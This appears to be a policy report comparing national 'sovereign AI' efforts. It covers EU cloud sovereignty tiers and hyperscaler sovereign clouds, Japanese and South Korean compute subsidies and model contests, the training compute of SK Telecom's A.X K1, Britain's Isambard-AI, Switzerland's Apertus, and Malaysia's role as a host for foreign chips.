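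If several governments needed JUPITER at once, Germany would be in a stronger position as the host country because it would have the building, the staff and the power supply, regardless of the sharing rules. Smaller contributors would rely on German cooperation as well as EU law.

The gigafactory contracts give governments a weaker promise. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, a consortium must try "on a best-efforts basis" to give public customers priority and a single undivided block of chips, and the two sides must agree on the arrangements. This helps a government schedule a training run, but it would not settle which government came first in a crisis. Countries without a gigafactory can buy computing time at one, but they would need a contract in place before the crisis began.

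Even with full access, capacity would limit what the pool could do. A supercomputer can run an open-weight model for a few ministries, but EuroHPC did not design its machines to replace the commercial clouds where thousands of public bodies store files and run everyday software.

### The proposed sovereignty tiers

Three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. These figures come from the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposal meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and reduce public bodies' dependence on foreign cloud companies.

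Its central measure is a scale with four levels, which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from countries outside the EU |
| 3 | European ownership, control and staff |
| 4 | Full transparency and control over the supply chain, with no outside interference |

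Cloud companies would have their services assessed against these levels. Each government would then assess the risks and decide which level each of its public services needs. A defence ministry might need level 4, while a museum's ticketing system could use level 1. The act would not restrict what private companies buy.

Much would depend on the national assessments. A government that put nearly all its services at level 1 could keep using American clouds with servers in Frankfurt or Paris, but putting health records and tax systems at level 3 would exclude any American-owned cloud from handling them. In *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects "immediate and material implications" for American hyperscalers and sees the act's preference for open source as a threat to sellers of proprietary software.

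The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it and can change the levels before doing so. It was not yet law in early December 2026.

### Sovereign clouds from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

American cloud companies began offering "sovereign" services in Europe around 2020. At first these mainly addressed privacy law, after the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States. In *Tech's 'Sovereignty Washing' in Europe Will Ripple in the Global South*, Sukumar (2025) explains that Europeans now also fear that an American company could cut them off. One reason is that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft e-mail in 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

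The simplest products leave the American company in charge but add technical controls. For example, customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems, so Microsoft cannot read their stored data. Amazon and Microsoft have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Stanford HAI regards such promises as an admission that the companies remain subject to American orders. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval.

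Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026 with a planned investment of €7.8 billion. It is physically separate from Amazon's other clouds and owned by German subsidiaries. Staff who live in the EU run it, and Amazon plans to require that they also be EU citizens. This arrangement makes it harder for Amazon's headquarters in Seattle to switch off a server, but the subsidiaries still belong to an American company.

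Microsoft and Google have given up more control in France. Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the IT company Capgemini, runs Microsoft's cloud software. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, runs Google's. Both companies designed their services for SecNumCloud, France's strictest cloud security standard, which caps non-European shareholdings at 24 per cent individually and 39 per cent combined. An American court would find it much harder to reach Thales than an Amazon subsidiary.

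All three hyperscalers also sell systems with no connection to their global networks, mainly to armies and intelligence services. Google says its version can stay disconnected permanently. Such a system should keep working after an order to cut off its connection, though it would eventually need new software and spare parts.

#### The charge of "sovereignty washing"

Critics accuse the companies of "sovereignty washing", or selling cosmetic changes as independence. The companies can reply that the controls are real and that customers would lose a lot by leaving. European clouds are smaller and usually offer fewer services, while a sovereign version of an American cloud gives a hospital most of the standard version's tools and protects its data better. Stanford HAI agrees that these products meet real needs, but finds that they also make customers more reliant on the same few companies.

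Both sides have a point because they are often talking about different risks. Encryption is good protection against someone reading a file, but it does not keep the file available if the cloud company stops the service. A hospital would then lose access to its data even if it held its own keys. AI adds a difficulty because chips normally have to work on decrypted data. "Confidential computing" limits the exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor, but it does not keep the data available if the service stops.

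The charge is therefore strongest against the simplest products when companies sell them as protection from a cut-off. It is weaker against Amazon's separate European cloud, and weaker still against Bleu and S3NS, where French staff run the servers and French companies would receive any order. However, Bleu and S3NS cannot replace the updates from Microsoft and Google. Without those updates, their services would probably keep running for some time, but staff would struggle to repair newly discovered security flaws, and new AI models and features would stop arriving.

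Sukumar objects instead that some of the new products change too much. Amazon is moving parts of the internet's address system into a European version and plans a European body to issue the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A government security official would help to manage the parent company of its European business. Sukumar worries that governments elsewhere will demand the same and use it for censorship or surveillance. Buyers in Paris or Berlin have little reason to consider this risk of sovereign clouds, since people in other countries would bear most of it.

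### The French projects at the three levels of control

| | Location | Operator | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay | France | French, public | American (Nvidia) |
| Adastra | France | French, public | American (AMD) |
| Alice Recoque (due in 2027) | France | French, public | American (AMD) |
| Mistral's data centre | France | French, private | American (Nvidia) |
| MGX-backed campus at Fouju (planned) | France | Not settled; Emirati, French and American partners | Probably American |
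| Brookfield's data centres | France | Canadian-owned landlord; tenants may be American | Depends on tenants, probably American |
| Bleu and S3NS | France | French, with American software | Probably American |

France holds two of the three levels for its public machines and for Mistral's data centre, more than most of the Gulf projects can offer their hosts. It is least certain who will operate the computing at the private campuses, where most of the money is. If American cloud companies rent most of the space at Fouju and in Brookfield's buildings, French operators could have a smaller share of the country's AI compute than they have now, even as the total grows many times over. France's share of Europe's capacity would still rise, and so would Europe's share of the world's. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe will have only about 5 per cent of the world's capacity in 2031.

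The scheme also puts Mistral and S3NS in the same position, although a dispute would affect them differently. An American ban on software support would hurt S3NS within months. It would hurt Mistral less, because Mistral writes its own models and much of the software that serves them, though it also relies on Nvidia's software to run the chips. A ban on new chips might hurt Mistral first, since a company that trains large models needs new hardware sooner than one that mostly hosts other organisations' files.

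## Japanese and South Korean support for domestic cloud and model companies

Japan and South Korea both have telecoms and internet companies that can run AI clusters themselves, and the two governments pay them to buy more chips. Because these companies are domestic, they are subject to local law, as Mistral is in France, although most of the chips come from Nvidia. South Korea also holds a contest to choose the companies that will build its national foundation models.

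Chatham House, a London think tank, finds that Japan's main motive is to raise productivity, because its working population is shrinking quickly, while South Korea cares more about independence. South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government.

### Japan's subsidies for cloud operators

Japan's economy ministry, METI, helps pay for AI chips under a 2022 law on economic security. The law lets the government list essential products, such as antibiotics and batteries, and subsidise companies that secure their supply. The list includes cloud services. If METI approves a company's plan to install AI chips in Japan, the ministry pays up to half the cost.

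| Company | Maximum subsidy approved in 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥56.9 billion |
| SoftBank | ¥47.4 billion |
| KDDI | ¥10.2 billion |
| Highreso | ¥7.7 billion |
| Rutilea | ¥2.5 billion |
| GMO Internet | ¥1.9 billion |

The subsidies total about ¥127 billion, or roughly $0.8 billion. SoftBank and KDDI are large telecoms companies, but Sakura Internet was a small web-hosting business, and its subsidy was more than twice its annual sales. In 2024 Sakura planned to spend ¥100 billion on about 10,000 chips.

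METI subsidises the purchase of hardware, whereas India's programme subsidises the user's hourly bill. Japanese operators own the chips, set their own prices and have to find their own customers. The Japanese government therefore does not pay for unused hours, as India may under its five-year purchases, but it has no guarantee that start-ups will get cheap access.

SoftBank had installed more than 10,000 GPUs by July 2025, with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops. That is about 13,700 H100-equivalents, or 0.07 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year.

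### Japan's public machines

METI also funds a public AI supercomputer, ABCI, which a national research institute runs in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. Companies as well as scientists can rent time on it. The current version opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, four times as many chips as the newest part of France's Jean Zay.

Japan's best-known supercomputer, Fugaku in Kobe, has no GPUs. It runs on general-purpose processors designed by Japan's Fujitsu, so Japan holds all three levels of control over it. However, these processors are poorly suited to AI. In 2024 researchers used almost 14,000 of them to train a language model with only 13 billion parameters.

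Fugaku's successor, due around 2030, will combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs. Japan is giving up its independence from foreign chip designers to get a machine that is good at AI.

### Announced spending and American investment

CNAS ranks Japan alongside the UAE for disclosed spending on sovereign AI, probably because CNAS counts announced plans and Japan has announced very large ones. In November 2024 the government promised at least ¥10 trillion, about $65 billion, in public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. The cloud subsidies in the table above are just over 1 per cent of that.

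Much of the rest is for making chips, especially at Rapidus, a state-backed company building an advanced factory in Hokkaido. If the CNAS total includes the whole plan, only a small part of Japan's "AI spending" pays for computing power usable for AI today.

American cloud companies have promised to invest far more than METI's subsidies. In January 2024 Amazon announced plans to invest ¥2.26 trillion in its Japanese cloud by 2027, about eighteen times the total in the table. In April Microsoft announced $2.9 billion over two years, and Oracle $8 billion over ten. These plans cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and a subsidy pays for only part of a project. But even if the Japanese companies invested three times what they received, Amazon's plan alone would be about six times their total investment.

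Another METI scheme, GENIAC, pays part of the computing bills of Japanese companies that develop AI models, and several of them have trained their models on Amazon's cloud. This gives developers more choice, but METI is also funding American competitors of the cloud operators it subsidises through the other scheme.

### South Korea's chip purchases

South Korea's science ministry pays cloud companies to buy, install and run chips, and distributes most of the computing time to researchers and developers. Each round has cost more than the last, though the number of chips has not grown.

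| Year | Budget | Chips | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ₩1.46 trillion | About 13,000 Nvidia H200s and B200s | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud, Kakao |
| 2026 | About ₩2 trillion | 10,000, including some Nvidia Vera Rubins | Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice Group |
| 2027 (planned) | ₩3.9 trillion | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubins | Not chosen |

The 2026 details come from 최 (2026), *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. Foreign companies could bid for the first time that year (최, 2026, *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*), but all three winners were Korean.

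The operators receive some of the capacity for their own use. Naver Cloud gets rights to 1,576 GPUs, worth ₩245.7 billion, in the 2026 round (정, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU사업서 사용권 1576장 확보*). This gives the companies a reason to bid, and it means the government's totals include some chips that are not available to the public.

The budget per chip would rise from about ₩112 million in 2025 to ₩390 million (roughly $290,000) in 2027. Vera Rubin chips are more powerful than the previous generation, Blackwell, and the price presumably also covers servers and networking. If each chip has the computing power of four H100s, the 2027 purchase will provide 40,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 0.02 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027 if global compute kept growing at its recent rate.

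It is not entirely clear what these chips will be for. In July the ministry was planning to spend about ₩4 trillion on 10,000 Vera Rubins as it expanded public AI services, according to *정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* (최, 2026). By October the budget for a new project to train a frontier model included the same number of chips at almost the same price. These are probably the same chips, in which case public services may have to compete with the training project for them.

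### The contest to build national models

South Korea's science ministry launched its foundation model contest in 2025 with five teams, each led by a domestic company. It eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. Naver's entry broke the requirement to build an independent model because it used a component with parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. A start-up, Motif Technologies, then joined through an extra selection round.

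In August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, by Lee (2026), reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user ratings for 25.

Motif scored highest on the part of the assessment that used an international benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It earned 11.9 of 25 points, against an average of 9.5, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Upstage did not lead in any of the five categories but still advanced. The ministry said this was because Motif had done less well on usability. Upstage had connected its model to Daum, a major Korean web portal, and was working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer.

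That decision makes sense as a way to get Korean models into use, but less so as a way to catch up with the frontier. On the full index, Motif 3 scored 47, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. In November the best Korean score was still 47, against 63 for the United States and 60 for China (안, 2026, *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*).

The three remaining teams are each getting about 1,000 Nvidia B200s for the second half of 2026, up from about 768. A ministry official told reporters that renting these for six months would cost about ₩40 billion per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). This is about $6.80 per chip-hour, or $2.90 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with roughly $1.60 per hour for an H200 in India's programme.

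The ministry will choose two finalists, each of which can use 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. It will choose them by the end of 2026 according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), or in February 2027 according to ZDNet Korea.

#### From a contest to a single project

Ryu Je-myung, the South Korean vice minister in charge, said in an interview that giving each company 1,000 GPUs would not keep them close to the frontier, and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

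South Korea's new frontier project, planned for 2027, would put ₩4.7 trillion ($3.48 billion) into one effort, possibly through a specially created company. Chips account for 83 per cent of the money and training data for the rest. Private investors would have to match the government's contribution.

The government would receive shares so that taxpayers benefit if the project succeeds. India is also acquiring shares in Sarvam, but only 1 to 2 per cent. A government that supplied half of a Korean company's capital could have a real say in how the company used its model, depending on the terms, which the ministry has not settled. The ministry has also not decided whether to admit foreign investors.

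Ryu considers it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies. The target is a model that comes close to the best Chinese ones, many of which are open-weight. Anyone can download the open-weight ones for free, but Chinese companies could stop publishing them, which is one argument for South Korea spending billions on its own models. Another is that a country that trains its own models also trains engineers who know how to improve them.

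### How SK Telecom built A.X K1

A.X K1, SK Telecom's entry for the contest's first stage, is unusually well documented. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers built the model in about four months. SK Telecom bought its own chips for the project, according to CNAS, while the government provided grants. The company released the model's parameters under a licence that permits commercial use.

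The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its layers contain small networks called experts. For each token, the model selects 8 of 192 experts in a layer and also uses one that is always active. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge without the computation needed to use every parameter for every token.

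Cheon and colleagues trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens in three stages. The first stage used 7 trillion tokens of general text, and the second used 1.66 trillion with more mathematics, science and code. The last used 600 billion tokens to train the model to handle longer documents. Training began on 1,024 Nvidia H200s, expanded to 1,536 after several days, and took about 73 days in all.

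The team added the extra chips because the first ones ran more slowly than expected. The model's experts were spread over many GPUs, and the network was too slow for the data they constantly had to exchange. At first each GPU performed about 95 trillion operations a second. Grouping the experts on fewer GPUs nearly tripled this, and other improvements brought it to 302 trillion, about 30 per cent of the chip's rated speed at the precision common in training. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore get very different amounts of work from them.

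Cheon and colleagues compared the result with two Chinese open-weight models from 2025. The scores are percentages.

| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| General knowledge in Korean (KMMLU) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Korean professional exams (KMMLU-Pro) | 68.1 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Korean linguistics (KoBALT) | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
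| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 32.4 | 39.1 | 38.4 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |

A.X K1 does well in mathematics but is far behind on long documents. In Korean, both Chinese models beat it on professional exams and linguistics, which is more surprising because one of the main arguments for national models is that foreign ones serve local languages badly.

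The Korean model has a cost advantage on Korean text. It splits an average Korean text into 527 tokens, compared with 812 for a system used by OpenAI and 906 for Alibaba's Qwen3. Each token takes a fixed amount of computation, so the Korean model needs 35 to 42 per cent fewer steps to process the same text.

SK Telecom trained its model's parameters from scratch, but the design borrows heavily from DeepSeek, and some of the training data was generated by other developers' open-weight models.

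### Estimating the training compute

A standard rule gives the number of operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations. For A.X K1, the calculation is:

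6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>

Cheon and colleagues planned to run 1,024 GPUs for 75 days at 384 trillion operations a second each, which gives a similar total of about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If all 1,536 GPUs had run for the full 73 days at the best speed the team measured, the total would have been 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The rule's answer is therefore probably accurate to within about 50 per cent.

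The project used at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, less than a third of the 9.3 million that India had approved for 237 smaller projects.

### Comparing A.X K1 with Anthropic's models

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A.X K1 used about a fiftieth of that number. At the same pace, its 1,536 chips would take ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and doing so in 73 days would require about 77,000 chips.

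The 10<sup>26</sup> figure is an upper limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of these models used far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so the gap between A.X K1 and some Claude models may be much smaller than fiftyfold. The gap with Anthropic's largest models could be larger because, as a commenter points out in backslashN's Shortform (2026), a statement about "most" models does not rule out that the biggest ones exceeded the limit.

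South Korea is also acquiring the chips for much larger training runs. A team with 1,000 B200s for six months could perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than five times the total for A.X K1, if its chips were as productive as SK Telecom's. A single team with 10,000 Vera Rubins, again counting each as four H100s, could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three to five months. A middle-sized country can evidently afford enough chips for one training run on the scale of many 2026 frontier models.

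But one such run would not be enough to catch up. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a company get more from the same number of operations. Anthropic found these improvements partly through experiments that are not counted in the figure for any finished model. If one run used all 10,000 Korean chips, none would be free for such experiments.

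Anthropic's figures also include post-training, in which a developer teaches a finished base model to reason and follow instructions, while the 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for A.X K1 covers only the training of the base model. Neither includes the ongoing computing power needed to serve users.

Motif joined the contest late with a small research team and still produced the highest-scoring Korean model, which suggests that skill matters a great deal. The frontier project may therefore gain as much from recruiting engineers like Motif's as from its ₩3.9 trillion of chips.

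### What a domestic operator adds

CNAS argues that countries that build their own data centres to escape American clouds merely shift their dependence to another part of the American supply chain. This is true of Japan and South Korea, which would struggle to replace Nvidia's chips. South Korea has started testing domestic chips for civil servants' AI tools (한, 2026, *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*), but its frontier project depends entirely on Nvidia.

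Even so, replacing American cloud and model companies with domestic ones that use American chips is worthwhile. Oracle would have to obey an American order to cut off a customer in Abu Dhabi, but using American chips would not by itself oblige SK Telecom or Sakura Internet to do the same. A Korean ministry that lost access to ChatGPT or Claude could also run A.X K1 on a domestic cluster.

Domestic operators also better protect data from American authorities. The CLOUD Act, which lets those authorities demand data stored abroad, applies to Amazon's data centres in Tokyo but generally not to Sakura's.

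However, some domestic operators are more independent than others. SoftBank's parent company is a partner in the American Stargate project and a major investor in OpenAI. It would have a lot to lose from defying the US government, even if no American law obliged SoftBank to cut off a Japanese customer. Sakura has far less at stake in the United States.

Japan and South Korea clearly have more control over each of their chips than the UAE will have over those in Stargate UAE, but they have fewer chips. South Korea's 2025 purchases are equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, while the first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus could hold the equivalent of about 200,000. If the UAE could keep even a quarter of that capacity running in an emergency, it would have more computing power than South Korea bought in 2025. However, the American operators would have to cooperate, and they might not be allowed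 to in a dispute with Washington.

Many people in South Korea would notice a cut-off from foreign AI services even if the government's chips kept running. In October 2026, nearly 19 million people there used ChatGPT, about 91 per cent of the country's AI app users. Domestic clusters could keep essential public services running, but they were not built to replace a service of that size.

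## Smaller programmes in Britain, Switzerland, Malaysia and South Africa

Few governments could spend what South Korea plans to spend on chips in 2027, and many have no large domestic cloud company to fund. Britain and Switzerland have put AI chips in public research centres instead. Malaysia hosts far more chips than those centres do, but foreign companies own most of them. A South African university is building a shared cluster with a grant of about $4 million.

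### Isambard-AI

Britain's public AI capacity grew from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Nearly all of the increase came from Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. Neither machine had gained more chips by April 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

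Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips, each about as fast as one H100. STFC's *Isambard-AI*, a design presentation from 2023, gives the machine's speed as 21 exaflops, which would suggest about 21,000 H100s. That figure is higher because it is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic common in training and runs twice as fast. It must also assume that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero, which doubles their nominal speed again. At the end of 2025, Isambard-AI had about 0.03 per cent of the world's AI compute.

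Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity* that a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI, which uses 5 megawatts. They rely largely on a consultancy's estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts. They put SpaceX's Colossus 2, one of the largest sites, at about 550,000 chips, a hundred times as many as Isambard-AI has.

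A machine of this size can still train a useful model. If all of Isambard-AI's chips were as productive as SK Telecom's were in training A.X K1, it could perform 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in six weeks, three times the total for the Korean model. It would need almost two years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>.

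Time on Isambard-AI is free. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and national science projects up to a million, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. A million GPU-hours would occupy the whole machine for nearly eight days.

Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that about three-quarters of the computer's time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. One of these companies, Cosine, is training a language model that a bank could run on its own servers if an American company withdrew its service. Cosine plans to offer the model early in 2027.

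Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, and some applicants have asked for ten times as much time as was available. India has had much more trouble finding users, even though it charges them only about a dollar an hour for an H100. Time on Isambard-AI is free, which attracts more requests, and the machine is a single large cluster, whereas India's chips are spread among fourteen suppliers.

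Two sets of consultants have assessed the British programme for the government. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that one of them, London Economics, counted 414 projects from 43 universities, and that about two-fifths of the users it surveyed said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users have some reason to answer favourably because they get free computing time.

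Technopolis estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of British demand for advanced computing. But it also put that demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, of which Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply at most 57 million, or less than 0.2 per cent. The 15 per cent figure appears to come from a survey that users of the national machines were especially likely to answer. The demand estimate is also surprisingly large, since meeting it would take about 4 million H100s running all year, or a fifth of the world's total at the end of 2025.

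### The machines planned for 2028 and 2030

The British government aims to reach 420 exaflops by 2030, twenty times the 2025 level. By the same measure, that is about 109,000 H100-equivalents. World AI compute would increase twentyfold in about two and a half years at its recent rate of growth, so Britain could meet its target on time and still have a smaller share of the world total than it has now.

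The British government has announced two new supercomputers at £750 million each. One is a general scientific machine in Edinburgh, which the Labour government cancelled in 2024 and revived the following year. Builders started work on the site in June 2026, and the machine should be about fifty times as powerful as the current national supercomputer, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) from EPCC, the university centre that will run it. In the autumn, EPCC was still choosing the hardware and expected the service to start in early 2028.

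In July UKRI, the public body that funds British research, removed a £275 million contract for the machine from the normal tendering process, citing government guidance on national security (UKRI, 2026). This should give UKRI more freedom to reject a supplier it does not trust, but it will also make its choice of supplier harder for outsiders to follow.

The other machine is for AI and is due in 2030. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £400 million of its budget for chips, including £150 million as an advance commitment to buy new designs from start-ups and British companies. The government promises to buy these products before they are ready, which helps the developers raise money to finish them. This could eventually give Britain some control over chip design, although a foreign factory would probably have to make the chips.

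### Delays at a private site

Investors have pledged £68 billion since January 2025, while the British government has committed £2 billion to public computing up to 2030. It has also designated five "AI Growth Zones", where it promises faster planning decisions and help with electricity.

The best-known private project is at Loughton in Essex, where Nscale, a British cloud company, planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). The site would have about ten times Isambard-AI's computing power and draw ten times as much electricity, at 50 megawatts. It was due to open in 2027, but Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that it may have to wait until the 2030s for enough electricity.

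In October 2026 Microsoft, the site's only announced customer, withdrew. Several outlets linked the decision to the power shortage, but Microsoft declined to comment, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Nscale could offer the space to British customers instead, which would give the country more control over how the chips were used, but the site would still need the electricity.

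Liz Kendall, the technology minister, has played down any idea of a race. "We shouldn’t try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, she said, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

### Apertus and the Swiss public supercomputer

Switzerland has already used a public machine to train a national model. The two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano, which has about 10,750 Nvidia chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's.

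The developers trained Apertus from scratch, starting with random parameters instead of another company's model. They first gathered about 15 trillion tokens of public text in more than a thousand languages and removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. During training, they left some tokens out when scoring the model's predictions, which made it less likely to memorise passages word for word.

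The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Training it took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), by the rule applied to A.X K1. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) puts the computing time at more than 10 million GPU-hours.

The Swiss team used up to 4,096 chips at once, and at that rate 10 million chip-hours would take about 100 days. Renting the same time at the prices India and South Korea pay would have cost roughly $16–29 million. The team did not have to pay that, but it used about a tenth of Alps's annual capacity, which other scientists could have used.

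#### Translation in Ticino

Apertus is well below the frontier, but it has practical uses. The government of Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton that includes Lugano, fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the fine-tuned model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. This is modest evidence, because CNAS gives no scores and appears to compare a model adapted for the task with one that was not.

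Ticino did not need a Swiss model to keep the documents confidential either, because it could have downloaded Llama Scout and run it on its own computers. But Apertus's developers published the training code and enough information to reconstruct the training data, which Meta has not done for Llama, so a government can check what went into Apertus.

Christoph argues that Apertus belongs in the budget for research or standard-setting, not in the "sovereignty column". He says that spending on sovereignty should increase what a government can demand from others, and that Switzerland cannot threaten to withhold a model that anyone can download.

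This view of sovereignty is narrow, because a country may also want a fallback that makes it harder for others to pressure it. But Apertus adds little as a fallback, since Switzerland could use stronger Chinese models for free. The project's more valuable result is probably a group of engineers who have trained a large model and could train another if foreign developers stopped publishing theirs.

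### Malaysia as a host for foreign companies

Malaysia imports billions of dollars' worth of AI chips but owns few of them. A foreign cloud company typically leases a building, often in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, and ships in its servers. Malaysian customs officials record an import, but the servers still belong to the company. Its engineers control access to them, and customers in other countries use the chips over the internet. Malaysia gains construction work, some permanent jobs, electricity sales and any taxes it has not waived to attract the company.

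Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, 25 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The GPUs cost $4.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced Megaspeed's owners and found possible ties to China.

Malaysia also has a domestic operator, the conglomerate YTL, which runs an Nvidia cluster in Johor and has developed a Malay-language model called ILMU. But foreign companies dominate the market, and the government has deliberately let in both American and Chinese ones.

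*Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) describes Malaysia's hosting of both American and Chinese cloud companies as a hedge. If the United States threatened to cut off Amazon's service, Malaysian customers could move to Alibaba, and vice versa. In exchange, Malaysia accepts that both the American and Chinese governments may be able to demand data from servers on its territory. The hedge works better for cloud services than for chips, because Chinese cloud companies abroad often rely on Nvidia too.

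#### Chips that pass through to China

Some of the chips do not stay in Malaysia. Epoch AI found from customs records that China reported importing $3.2 billion more in servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia reported exporting to China. Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because importing countries usually record where goods were made. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could count as Malaysian in China's figures but as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's.

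Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Britain hopes to have in public hands by 2030. They make up two-fifths of the alleged smuggling that Epoch AI could trace to particular cases. However, the allegation against Megaspeed comes from press reports, not an indictment, and Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

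C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the customs records. But C4ADS counted only shipments whose documents named the chips, and a careful smuggler would avoid naming them.

#### What Malaysia's government can regulate

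In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must notify the government at least 30 days in advance. The United States has its own licensing rules for chips sent to Malaysia, but Malaysian officials can inspect containers in Malaysian ports.

The permit covers the movement of hardware, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that remain in Johor. To control such rentals, the government would need rules for the operators. It could require them to report regularly how many chips each site holds and who its main customers are, as a condition of getting an electricity connection or a tax break. Inspectors could then check the number of chips, which would have revealed any shortfall at Megaspeed much sooner.

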